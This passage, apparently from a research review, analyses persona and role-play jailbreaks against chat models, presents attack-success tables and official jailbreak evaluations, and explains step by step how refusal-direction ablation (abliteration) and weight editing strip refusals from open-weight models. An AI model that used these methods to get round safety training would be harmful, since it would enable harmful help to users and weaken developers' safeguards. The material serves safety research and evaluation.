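| GPT-4o-mini | 98.7% | 1.3% | 4.8% | 5.0% | 48.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.2% | 0.8% | 3.7% | 4.4% | 54.6% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.6% | 24.6% | 0.2% | 9.6% | 59.8% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.6% | 87.5% | 4.6% | 5.6% | 49.3% | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.7% | 62.7% | 1.9% | 3.3% | 48.9% | 63.6% |

On plain requests, the persona removed three quarters of Qwen's refusals, about a third of DeepSeek's and an eighth of Llama's. Few of the lost refusals became successful attacks. Qwen produced one additional success for about every eight refusals removed, and DeepSeek produced one for about every 26. Qwen's increase is still substantial, from roughly 1 success to 50 out of 520 requests. Llama and DeepSeek each had between five and eight more successes.

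The persona raised ASR more on the TrustLLM prompts, from 24.9% to 41.8% for Qwen, from 24.0% to 36.4% for Llama and from 31.4% to 35.7% for DeepSeek. Those prompts are themselves jailbreaks, so this test combines the persona with another attack.

### Why the persona matters more in combination

The effect is clearest in Llama. Compared with a plain request, the persona alone raised the attack success rate (ASR) by 1.0 point, and persuasive rewording alone raised it by 44.7 points. Together they raised it by 75.9 points, about 30 more than the sum of their separate effects.

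Zhang and colleagues suggest that the persona weakens refusal, which leaves the model open to the other method. In a simple version of this idea, an attack must first avoid a refusal and then obtain harmful content:

ASR = (1 − r) × h

Here *r* is the share of requests that the model refuses, and *h* is the share of the remaining responses that are harmful. When *h* is low, removing refusals helps the attacker little. With the persona in place, GPT-4o-mini refused 1.3% of plain requests and the ASR was 5.0%, so *h* was about 5%. It refused 0.8% of the persuasively reworded requests and the ASR was 68.1%, so *h* was about 69%. Refusals were almost equally rare in both conditions, so the rewording must account for nearly all the additional harmful content.

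The claim that the persona contributes by weakening refusal has less support. The next table shows AdvBench results from Zhang and colleagues, who added a persona to three existing attacks. Each cell gives the figure for the attack alone, then the figure with the persona added.

| Target and existing attack | Refusals | ASR | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, machine-generated templates | 97.1% → 1.9% | 10.2% → 25.4% | 1.15 → 1.58 |
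| GPT-4o-mini, transliterated Arabic | 74.6% → 1.2% | 42.5% → 68.1% | 2.16 → 2.21 |
| GPT-4o-mini, persuasive rewording | 59.8% → 0.8% | 48.1% → 68.1% | 3.10 → 3.13 |
| GPT-4o, machine-generated templates | 99.8% → 5.2% | 10.4% → 14.8% | 1.13 → 1.56 |
| GPT-4o, transliterated Arabic | 90.0% → 68.3% | 26.9% → 51.0% | 1.73 → 2.22 |
| GPT-4o, persuasive rewording | 57.7% → 0.8% | 54.6% → 71.2% | 3.30 → 3.14 |

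In these results, large falls in refusals tend not to go with large rises in ASR, although they would if weaker refusal were the whole explanation. When the other attack was a template, GPT-4o's refusals fell by 95 points and its ASR rose by 4. A low *h* could explain that, since a template may obtain little content even when the model doesn't refuse. It cannot explain the result for transliterated Arabic, where the ASR rose by 24 points although refusals fell by only 22. Either the persona also changed the content of responses that were not refusals before, or the classifier and the judge disagreed about many responses. They disagreed about at least some, because the final refusal rate and ASR add up to 119%.

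The harm scores also cast doubt on whether the persona makes models more helpful. On GPT-4o-mini, it increased the ASR of persuasive rewording by 20 points and that of transliterated Arabic by nearly 26, but the average harm score hardly changed. On GPT-4o, the harm score for persuasive rewording fell. More responses counted as unsafe, so either the extra ones were mild or those that were already harmful became milder. The transfer results for Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek don't include harm scores, so Llama's ASR of 80.5% may overstate how much useful help it gave.

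One TrustLLM result contradicts the explanation. Adding the persona to machine-generated templates cut GPT-4o's refusals from 95.4% to 5.4%, but the ASR also fell slightly, from 43.1% to 40.7%. The starting ASR is suspect, though. The lowest possible harm score is 1 and the average for the templates alone was 1.34, so at most 34% of the responses can have scored above 1. The judge must therefore have called at least 9% of the responses unsafe while giving them a harm score of 1. GPT-4o-mini, the judge, was also one of the models under attack, and a judge from outside the experiment would have been preferable.

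### Choosing personas for success instead

The search scored personas on how well they prevented refusals, so a playful deflection counted as much as real help. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran it again on GPT-4o-mini, selecting for ASR instead. On TrustLLM, the resulting persona had an ASR of 45.1% when used alone, compared with 28.8% for the persona selected to reduce refusals and 22.5% for no persona. The new persona drew more harmful responses even though GPT-4o-mini refused 23.7% of prompts under it, compared with 3.4% under the earlier one.

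A persona selected to elicit harmful content can make a model produce it. The TrustLLM prompts already contain other attacks, so how far this holds for direct requests is unknown. GPT-4o-mini also scored the candidates during the search, so the search may have favoured a persona that exploits the judge's mistakes.

The persona selected for ASR did not raise ASR when combined with persuasive rewording. Rewording alone had an ASR of 44.1%, and adding the persona changed it to 43.7%, even though refusals fell from 70.9% to 11.8%. An attack can therefore make a model refuse far less often without making it more likely to help. Zhang and colleagues think the search fitted this persona too closely to being used alone.

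Their direct evidence about what happens inside a model comes from a single request to Llama-3.1-8B. They estimated which words in the prompt most influenced the response. These included words from the harmful request when there was no persona, but adding the persona replaced them with words describing the required style. That would explain a reply that follows the style and doesn't apologize, but one example cannot establish a general mechanism.

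An independent study supports the claim that personas interact with other attacks. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote attack prompts against seven open-weight models in their default state, then resent them with ordinary personas in the system prompt. The personas described personality traits and were not designed to affect safety. Plain harmful requests had an ASR of 0% with or without a persona.

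When combined with an existing attack, the same personas had a large effect. One raised the ASR against Llama-2-7B from 2% to 58%. In another test, a persona lowered the ASR against Llama-3.1-8B from 54% to 2%. Park and colleagues also tried 15 role prompts of the kind users share with one another. The attack's ASR was 14% by default, and the roles changed it by between −10 and +50 points.

Park and colleagues found that at least one of five personas raised the attack success rate in 18 of 21 pairings of model and attack. This count is weaker evidence than it looks, because if the personas made no difference, at least one would still beat the default by chance in about five of every six pairings, or 17 or 18 of the 21. The size of the largest shifts is more convincing. Their direction also matters, since a persona that only weakened refusal would not make an attack fail. An attack tuned to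 a model's default state may stop working when the system prompt changes.

### The system prompt as a safeguard

A system prompt can assign a persona, but it can also tell a model to be careful. Meta released Llama 2 in 2023 with a default system prompt that instructed the model to avoid harmful content. Anyone running the model could delete this prompt. Huang and colleagues, who created the MaliciousInstruct set of requests, reported that year that the chat models complied with more harmful requests without the default prompt.

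Zhang and colleagues tested whether safety wording could counteract their personas in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Without a persona, both models refused about 99% of the AdvBench requests. With one, GPT-4o refused 0.8% and GPT-4o-mini refused 1.3%. Adding a short instruction not to adopt a bad persona raised GPT-4o's refusals to 48.5%, but GPT-4o-mini's to only 5.0%. A template that told the model to put safety first brought refusals to 16.2% for GPT-4o and 18.5% for GPT-4o-mini. They measured only refusals, so the test doesn't show whether the wording reduced harmful compliance.

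A system prompt did better against attacks that disguise a request, for example by translating part of it or formatting it as code. *Constitutional adapters* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they run, reports that on short inputs a system prompt defended about as well as the paper's own trained add-ons. The researchers suspected that this depended on the prompt being close to the attack, since earlier work found that models attend less to the system prompt as a conversation grows. If the researchers are right, a safety prompt that works on the first message may fail after a long exchange.

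### Official tests with known jailbreaks

Government institutes have tested open-weight models against jailbreaks that were already public. These tests cover many kinds of attack and do not isolate the effect of a persona, but some distinguish compliance from useful help. In May 2024, the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), scored responses for correctness and completeness as well as compliance, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The institute found that all the anonymised models it tested were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks.

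The US government's CAISI tested three DeepSeek models in 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the most secure of them, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for US reference models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* adds that CAISI ran downloaded weights and got detailed answers on topics such as phishing and malware in 95% to 100% of tests, compared with 5% to 12% for the US models. The US models included OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is also open-weight, so the gap partly reflects differences between developers.

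For its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It tried 30 public jailbreaks and used the most effective one for each model. Automated graders decided whether each response fully complied, and CAISI separately counted how many of the keywords expected in a detailed answer the response contained. This count measures how specific a response is, but not whether it is correct. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests even under the best jailbreak. The jailbreak also tended to make its responses less detailed.

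GLM-5.2 helped with other offensive work without a jailbreak. It never refused during ten tasks that required it to develop software exploits step by step and contained no openly malicious wording. Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3 also assisted with exploit development and offensive cyber operations without objection in a joint US and UK evaluation, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI described those results as preliminary and based on a small set of benchmarks.

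The AI Security Institute (AISI) also measures how much effort a jailbreak takes, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference between models for some kinds of malicious request. AISI's Xander Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Testers took five hours to get past safeguards against biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content, but they eventually succeeded against every system. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak, as capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

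Jailbreaking a model does not always cause the loss of detail that CAISI saw in GLM-5.2. *Security Stress Test*, from FAR.AI, reports success rates of 98% to 100% for three attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. While jailbroken, the model gave highly detailed responses and kept nearly all its usual ability in biology, chemistry and coding. FAR.AI ran the attacks through DeepSeek's hosted service, so they did not require access to the weights.

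In a wider comparison for the industry consortium MLCommons, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful prompts to eight open-weight models, first unchanged and then rewritten with eleven known attacks. The attacker could write only the user's message, so the test excludes personas in the system prompt. Evaluators scored whether a response legitimised the harm or enabled it. This distinction matters because a persona may produce hateful opinions without giving practical help. The overall rate of unsafe responses, which combines the two, rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Attacks based on role-play and templates were among the most effective.

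The rise was about 21 points for the three smaller models, which implies that the average for the five larger ones barely changed. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. They may be robust, or may not have understood the rewritten prompts. Maple and colleagues also consider that a model may refuse because it recognises the form of a jailbreak. Such a model could also refuse a harmless request written in that form.

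## What is the refusal direction, and what does removing it do?

The refusal direction is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful instructions and its average activations on harmless ones, at one layer and one token position. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied it in 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When they removed the direction from the residual stream, the models answered most of the harmful requests they had previously refused. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests. Later work disputes whether a single direction controls refusal.

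### A difference of two averages

Arditi and colleagues gave each model a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones. They recorded the residual stream just after each instruction, before the model had written anything. By then the model has read the whole request, so the stream may already contain information about whether to refuse. They averaged the vectors within each set and subtracted one average from the other:

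v = mean(h on harmful instructions) − mean(h on harmless instructions)

A model's activations on a single instruction about explosives also reflect the instruction's chemistry content, length and phrasing. Averaging over many instructions cancels out much of this, leaving whatever the harmful instructions share and the harmless ones lack. Dividing *v* by its length gives a vector *r* of length 1 that points in the same direction. Each layer and token position yields a different *v*, so the team chose one per model by testing the candidates on other instructions.

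Suppose the residual stream had two entries instead of several thousand. If the harmful average were (6, 7) and the harmless average were (3, 3), then *v* would be (3, 4). Dividing *v* by its length, 5, would give *r* = (0.6, 0.8).

Directional ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along *r*:

h' = h − (h·r)r

The dot product *h·r* multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds the results, which measures how far *h* extends along *r*. For *h* = (5, 5), it is 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7. Subtracting 7*r*, or (4.2, 5.6), leaves *h'* = (0.8, −0.6). Now *h'·r* = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so nothing remains along *r*. A later layer that reads the stream in this direction gets zero for every request, harmful or not. In a stream with 4,096 entries, the other 4,095 dimensions are unchanged, which is why a model can lose its refusals and still write good code.

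In the example, the harmless average extends 4.2 along *r* and the harmful average 9.2. Ablation sets both to zero, so it does not make a harmful request look like a harmless one, and it also changes how the model processes harmless requests. Young lists the gap between zero and the harmless average among the causes of collateral damage, and some later versions of the edit try to correct for it. Addition has less of this problem, because adding *v* moves the harmless average from 4.2 to 9.2, exactly matching the harmful average along *r*.

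### The causal evidence

A vector can separate harmful from harmless instructions without playing any role in refusal. Harmful instructions mention weapons and malware more often, so the vector might reflect only that difference in topic. Arditi and colleagues therefore ablated the direction to test whether refusal depends on it, and added it to test whether it is enough to cause refusal.

The researchers tested ablation on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of them. The researchers then removed the direction at every layer and token position, because a later layer could otherwise write it back into the residual stream. The models refused less often and produced unsafe text. To measure this, the researchers checked the responses for refusal phrases and used Llama Guard 2 to judge their safety.

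In the addition test, adding *v* at a single layer made the models refuse harmless instructions that they would normally answer. Together, the two tests are much better evidence than a correlation, and the same pattern appeared in five model families.

Arditi and colleagues call the direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal. "Necessary" here means that refusals largely disappear without it. Other parts of the model may be just as necessary.

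It is also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues named it for its effect on refusal, but allow that it may represent harm or danger instead. Young reviews work that gives some reason to think so. In one study, models encoded the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. In another, the researcher matched the harmless prompts to the harmful ones by topic and no longer found a direction that controlled refusal. The usual method may therefore depend partly on differences in topic, or on the recognition of harm, that a more careful comparison removes.

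### From activations to weights

Ablation while the model runs requires software that alters the residual stream after every step, but editing the weights makes that software unnecessary. A weight matrix produces every vector that the model adds to the stream, whether it is a token's initial representation or a layer's output. If none of those matrices can produce an output with a component along *r*, the stream never contains one. This is mathematically the same as deleting the component after each addition, so the edited copy behaves like the original with ablation switched on. The equivalence depends on the architecture. Young points out that some models rescale a layer's output after the matrix has produced it, which lets part of the removed direction back into the stream.

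### HarmBench with and without a system prompt

Arditi and colleagues tested the weight edit on 159 standard behaviours from HarmBench. They ran six of the models with their default system prompts, as HarmBench specifies, and again with no system prompt.

| Edited model | ASR with default system prompt | ASR with no system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
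| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The system prompt made little difference to the Qwen models, and none of the three differences is much larger than chance could produce with 159 requests. In the Llama 2 models, it prevented most of the attacks that succeeded without it. The edit removed the refusals that Llama 2 gives without being told to, but the edited models evidently still followed many of the safety instructions in Llama 2's default prompt.

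The table doesn't show why the two families differ. Qwen's default prompt only describes the model as a helpful assistant and contains no safety instruction. The Qwen models might have followed Llama's prompt if they had been given it. The right-hand column applies to someone who runs an edited model at home and deletes the system prompt.

### How many directions carry refusal?

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They accepted a direction if adding more of it made refusal steadily more likely and removing it made the model answer harmful requests without much change to its responses to harmless requests. Many directions met these criteria, and some of them formed what the team calls concept cones.

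A cone of *N* dimensions contains every direction that results from mixing *N* perpendicular vectors in amounts that are not negative:

λ_1 b_1 + λ_2 b_2 + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ_i ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

Each direction in the cone has to control refusal by itself. In a two-dimensional cone, this includes *b_1*, *b_2* and any direction between them. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. They checked each cone by drawing 256 directions from it and ablating them one at a time. As the number of dimensions rose, the weakest directions became much less effective, especially in small models. Five is therefore better read as the size at which the method still found cones than as the true number of dimensions of refusal.

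Perpendicular directions can still affect each other. When the team ablated one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other also became weaker in later layers, because those layers compute new values from the altered activations. They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence, which two directions meet if ablating either one leaves the other's angle to the activations unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that approximately met this condition and still controlled refusal, although each new one tended to have a lower attack success rate than the last. Text alone can suppress at least one of them. Adversarial suffixes optimised partly to do so jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did.

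In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed a separate difference of means for each of 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, help with crime, requests that lacked information and requests that exceeded the model's abilities. They compared the resulting vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Gemma 2 9B, the values were typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular.

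The directions nevertheless had nearly the same effect when the team added them. As the team increased the strength, all three models tested refused more of both the harmful and the harmless prompts, whichever direction was used. At the chosen strength, Gemma refused at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the harmless ones for every direction. The style of refusal did vary, with directions from incomplete requests producing terse expressions of confusion and those from harmful requests producing moral or legal objections.

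To explain this, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A small core of features was active in many kinds of refusal, and a longer list appeared in only one or a few kinds. Each refusal direction would then be a different mixture of largely the same features. The near-identical rates are weaker evidence than they look, though, because differences between the directions can't show up when a model refuses almost everything.

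Iterative nullspace projection finds even more directions. It identifies a direction that separates two kinds of example, removes it from the data, and repeats the process on what remains. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) recovered 22 directions for refusal this way. A difference of means always yields a single direction, so it could not have found the other 21. But nullspace projection is biased toward finding too many, because it continues as long as it can find information that distinguishes refusal, and a model may carry such information without using it.

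### How many have to be removed?

These results all concern how a model represents refusal. Whether removing one direction is enough to suppress refusal is a separate question, and the evidence on it is more favourable to Arditi and colleagues. If refusal requires several directions to be present at once, removing any one of them is enough, but if each can produce a refusal without the others, an attacker would have to remove them all.

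In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) measured the steering dimensionality of refusal, which they define as the smallest number of dimensions that reliably controls a behaviour. Each added dimension should strengthen control up to that number and add little beyond it. They tried one, two, three and five dimensions on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, and counted a response only if it was coherent and showed the intended change.

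A single direction was enough to control refusals that came from safety training. Adding one direction induced refusal almost as well as adding five, and ablating one suppressed refusals of harmful requests. Three ways of extracting the directions gave similar results, which agrees with the finding by Wollschläger and colleagues that many different directions can control refusal.

When the prompt told the model to refuse everything, including a question about nuclear fusion, even five dimensions didn't reliably control refusal. This partly fits the Llama 2 results on HarmBench, where models without their refusal direction still refused when instructed to. But in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, one direction also suppressed refusal when the prompt told the model to refuse only harmful requests. Llama 2's long default prompt may be harder to override than their short instruction, or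 the newer models may differ. HarmBench also requires an attempt at the harmful task, while their test required only a coherent response that did not refuse. They tested two small models, with 50 prompts per condition.

*Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* reports that the model stopped refusing some requests only after many directions had been removed. The experiment removed 22 directions in order and recorded when each refusal first became a non-refusal. Requests that involved physical harm or harassment took more removals than others. However, the context had already set the model to refuse, so this was closer to refusal on instruction than to ordinary refusal. The extraction method also determined the order of removal, so a request that the model stopped refusing at the tenth direction may have needed only that direction removed, not the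 nine before it.

Removing several directions at once can work better than removing one, but the evidence for this comes from one small model. Wollschläger and colleagues ablated growing numbers of their independent directions together in Gemma 2 2B. The attack success rate rose with each added direction, which suggests that the directions capture different parts of refusal. It took four to outperform the single difference-of-means direction, and adding more brought diminishing returns. Combining difference-of-means directions from several layers brought no gain.

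In the other experiment, Joad and colleagues ablated one direction at a time. A direction built from a mixture of all 11 categories turned 87.1% of refused harmful prompts into non-refusals in Qwen-7B, 81.1% in Gemma 2 9B and 69.5% in Llama 3 8B. Directions built from single categories were much less effective, with 26 of 33 results below 20%. The categories therefore seem to share a component that a single direction can remove, if it is estimated from sufficiently varied prompts. However, the mixed direction had an advantage because it drew on every category in the test.

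The same paper reports that ablating a safety-derived direction nearly eliminated refusals in the safety categories but left 30% to 50% of refusals in other categories. This seems inconsistent with the low figures for single categories. Each direction came from only 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, so the choice of prompts may explain much of the variation.

Young concludes from the wider literature that a representation with many dimensions does not establish that an attacker must remove many of them. He cites one method that removed several directions and outperformed removing a single one, but notes that each extra direction removed also takes away some of the model's capacity. Wang and colleagues found that ablating three or five dimensions made Qwen2.5-3B's responses less coherent. For ordinary safety refusals in the chat models tested so far, removing one well-chosen direction eliminates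 most of the refusal that ablation can remove, and removing more has brought modest gains. Developers may be able to change this through the training data. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) links the geometry to that data and finds that training on more varied openings for refusals can make ablation less effective.

### What the edit costs

Arditi and colleagues found that removing the refusal direction changed little on most tests of knowledge and reasoning. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. They point out that many of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, subjects close to those models refuse to discuss.

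Wollschläger and colleagues saw the same fall in seven newer models. Ablating the difference-of-means direction lowered TruthfulQA scores by 3.0 points (Qwen 2.5 3B) to 8.3 points (Gemma 2 9B). The drop was about 40% smaller on average with their optimised directions, because the search for them penalised changes to harmless responses. At least part of the damage therefore comes from choosing the direction imprecisely, and better methods can avoid that part.

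Automated tools also try to limit side effects. A common check compares the probabilities that the original and edited models assign to the first token of a response to a harmless prompt, and rejects edits that change them too much. Young capped this change at the same level for every edit he compared but found that this did not reliably limit the loss of capability. Because the check covers only the first token, it can miss a model that begins its answer normally but does worse later on.

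Removing the refusal direction gives an attacker access to the skills a model already had, which may not include skill at harmful work. In one study that Young cites, removing a single direction raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but its score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50.

### Edited models and models trained to comply

Someone with the weights can also remove refusal by training. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) compared three ways of making Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B comply with harmful requests: abliteration, fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with harmful answers, and reinforcement learning in which the model wrote its own answers and a judge model rewarded the harmful ones. All three methods raised direct harmful compliance close to the top of a five-point scale.

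The side effects differed widely. In the table, GSM8K tests school mathematics, HumanEval tests programming, IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions exactly, and ToxiGen tests whether it recognises hateful statements. The last column shows how often the model made up information about things that don't exist, so lower is better.

| Model | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval | TruthfulQA | ToxiGen | Made-up answers |
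|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 83.8 | 85.4 | 68.9 | 62.9 | 83.4 | 60.8% |
| Qwen, abliterated | 84.7 | 84.8 | 69.5 | 60.2 | 68.4 | 75.5% |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | 74.6 | 71.3 | 24.9 | 45.9 | 58.7 | 96.8% |
| Qwen, reinforcement | 83.7 | 84.1 | 66.8 | 60.0 | 82.9 | 98.8% |
| Llama, original | 76.9 | 68.3 | 60.3 | 55.0 | 84.9 | 16.0% |
| Llama, abliterated | 77.0 | 66.5 | 60.9 | 50.8 | 83.0 | 12.5% |
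| Llama, fine-tuned | 2.4 | 0.0 | 23.6 | 41.4 | 43.2 | 98.3% |
| Llama, reinforcement | 77.5 | 68.9 | 60.9 | 45.0 | 76.0 | 97.0% |

Abliteration barely changed scores in mathematics, programming and instruction-following. Scores fell most clearly on TruthfulQA in both models and on ToxiGen in Qwen, where the drop was 15 points. Both tests cover topics related to refusal, so editing the refusal direction could plausibly affect them without affecting mathematics.

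The fine-tuned models lost far more capability. A Llama model solved only 2.4% of school mathematics problems and none of the programming tasks, which makes it hardly useful to anyone. These results probably overstate the damage that fine-tuning has to do, and attackers who tune more carefully may lose less. Kabir and Tiganj explain that they trained for longer and accepted the degradation because stopping earlier would have left harmful compliance noticeably below the level of the other methods. They also did not match the training settings of the two methods or repeat the runs with different random seeds.

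Reinforcement learning preserved most capabilities but made the models agree to almost anything. They claimed to have completed actions they could not perform and described nonexistent things in nearly every test. Abliteration changed this behavior much less, and in opposite directions in the two models.

The methods also differed in whether the models still recognised harm. Kabir and Tiganj asked each model whether a request violated safety policy and whether a safe assistant should refuse it. The models trained by reinforcement learning answered much as the originals did, even about requests they would carry out when asked directly. The fine-tuned models mostly lost the ability to recognise harm. Abliterated Llama kept it, and abliterated Qwen lost part of it. Removing the refusal direction can therefore leave a model able to say that it should refuse, which supports the view that recognising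 harm and declining to help are partly separate.

A prompt that asked the models to consider safety before answering reduced harmful compliance in some of them. In the models trained by reinforcement learning, it lowered the average harm score from 5.0 to 1.0 for Qwen and from 5.0 to 2.7 for Llama. It also made the abliterated models less harmful, with a larger effect on Llama than on Qwen. Fine-tuned Qwen's score fell only from 4.8 to 4.1, but fine-tuned Llama's fell from 4.9 to 2.5, a slightly larger drop than in the Llama model trained by reinforcement learning. Kabir and Tiganj describe the fine-tuned models as barely responsive, which is true only of Qwen.

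Putting the original refusal direction back into the activations restored much of the refusal behaviour in the abliterated models, some in those trained by reinforcement learning, and almost none in the fine-tuned models. This is partly expected, since abliteration had removed that direction. But it confirms that abliteration left the rest of the refusal mechanism largely in place, whereas fine-tuning had changed the model more broadly.

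The near-maximum harm scores also don't distinguish complying with a request from helping with it. Kabir and Tiganj ran a further test on prompts from HarmBench and BabyBLUE, a benchmark that checks whether a jailbroken answer is valid or invented. Abliterated Qwen complied with 68.7% of the requests, but it both complied and gave a valid answer on 53.8%. For abliterated Llama, the figures were 77.6% and 60.0%. Fine-tuned Llama, whose capabilities were damaged, both complied and gave a valid answer on 30.9%.

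## How does a role-play prompt turn a refusal into compliance?

A chat model can represent a request as harmful and still comply with it. Abliterated models do this because their weights have been edited, and role-play prompts produce a similar result without changing the weights. In the models studied so far, activations over the request still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but activations at the start of the answer distinguish them much less clearly. In one study that broke such prompts into components, the scenario and the response instructions increased harmful compliance more than the persona did.

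### Recognising harm and refusing are partly separate

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's activations at two positions in the prompt: the last token of the user's request, and the last token of the whole input, which ends with the template markers that close the user's turn and open the assistant's. The request is complete by both positions, so the activations at either can draw on all of it. Researchers usually extract the refusal direction at the later position.

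Removing the template markers reduced refusals of AdvBench requests from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2 7B, from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen2 7B and from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama 3 8B. This suggests that part of the refusal forms only after the model has processed the request. However, a prompt without the markers is also unlike those used in post-training, which could by itself weaken refusal.

To find out what each position encodes, the team looked at the models' mistakes, meaning harmful requests that they answered and harmless ones that they refused. At the end of the request, the team averaged the activations for ordinary harmful requests and for ordinary harmless ones. They then scored each new request by which average it resembled more, across all *L* layers:

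Δ = (1/L) × Σ [cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless)]

Here *h* is the activation at one layer and each *μ* is an average at that layer. A positive score means the request looks more like the harmful ones. They calculated a similar score for refusal at the end of the input.

At the end of the request, activations for the requests that the model handled wrongly mostly grouped by content. Harmful requests that the model went on to answer still resembled other harmful requests. At the end of the input, the activations grouped by behaviour, so the same harmful requests resembled harmless ones that the model answers. The scores measure only similarity between activations, although Zhao and colleagues call them the model's "beliefs".

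A separate experiment tested whether directions taken from the two positions have different effects. The team followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, the right answer is "No", which is also how a refusal might begin. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This suggests that the two directions encode different things. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity was only about 0.1.

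Without the added question, either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction raised refusals to 94% at the best layer, and the refusal direction raised them to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in Llama 2 and Qwen2, so recognising harm may not always be enough to trigger a refusal.

The separation also varies by layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the two directions in Llama-3.1-8B are closely aligned in the middle layers and diverge in the late ones. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found them nearly perpendicular in OpenAI's gpt-oss, with a cosine of 0.16. But among the four models in that paper, refusal appeared to depend specifically on harm in only two and on broader moral content in a third, while the result for the fourth was unclear. Zhao and colleagues tested only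 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and describe their result as an existence proof.

### Different jailbreaks act at different points

Zhao and colleagues compared how jailbreaks changed the refusal and harmfulness scores. Adversarial suffixes and jailbreak templates generally lowered the refusal score but sometimes left the harmfulness score high. Persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harmfulness score, making the request resemble a harmless one. This may help explain why Zhang and colleagues found that a persona and persuasive rewording worked so well together, since the two could weaken different parts of the process.

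Chua and colleagues found a similar split in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Successful prompts based on DAN, a persona jailbreak, activated the harmfulness direction but suppressed the refusal direction. An attack that disguised requests as code suppressed both. PAIR, which rewrites a request repeatedly, suppressed the harmfulness direction but activated the refusal direction, and the models still complied. An active refusal direction therefore doesn't guarantee a refusal, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that jailbreaks work simply by switching that direction off.

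*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that when attacks were spread over several messages, directions taken from the end of the request separated cases better in most settings than directions taken after it. This again suggests that the harmfulness signal is the more stable of the two.

Light fine-tuning also seems to leave the harmfulness signal in place. Zhao and colleagues trained models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but their harmfulness scores hardly changed. This is compatible with the loss of harm recognition in Kabir and Tiganj's fine-tuned models, because they trained those models heavily and asked them whether requests were harmful instead of measuring activations. A stable internal signal could be useful for monitoring prompts.

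### Four wrappers and matched requests

Most of this work compares harmful requests with harmless ones on other topics, and treats a jailbreak as a single block of text. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) tried to avoid both problems in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They matched each of 520 AdvBench and 400 HarmBench requests with a harmless one they wrote on the same topic, with the same grammatical form and requested format. They also wrote four role-play wrappers, set in academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a security exercise and historical research. They put the wrappers in the user's message, so an ordinary user could send them.

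Nobody outside the team validated the counterparts. One AdvBench counterpart was still harmful and another was malformed, but leaving out both pairs changed each later intervention result by at most 0.81 percentage points.

The team tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B. Refusal rates ranged from 41.0% to 99.4% without a wrapper, and from 0% to 10.4% when averaged over the four wrappers. The table shows these rates and harmful compliance from a second experiment on 257 of the AdvBench requests and 200 from HarmBench.

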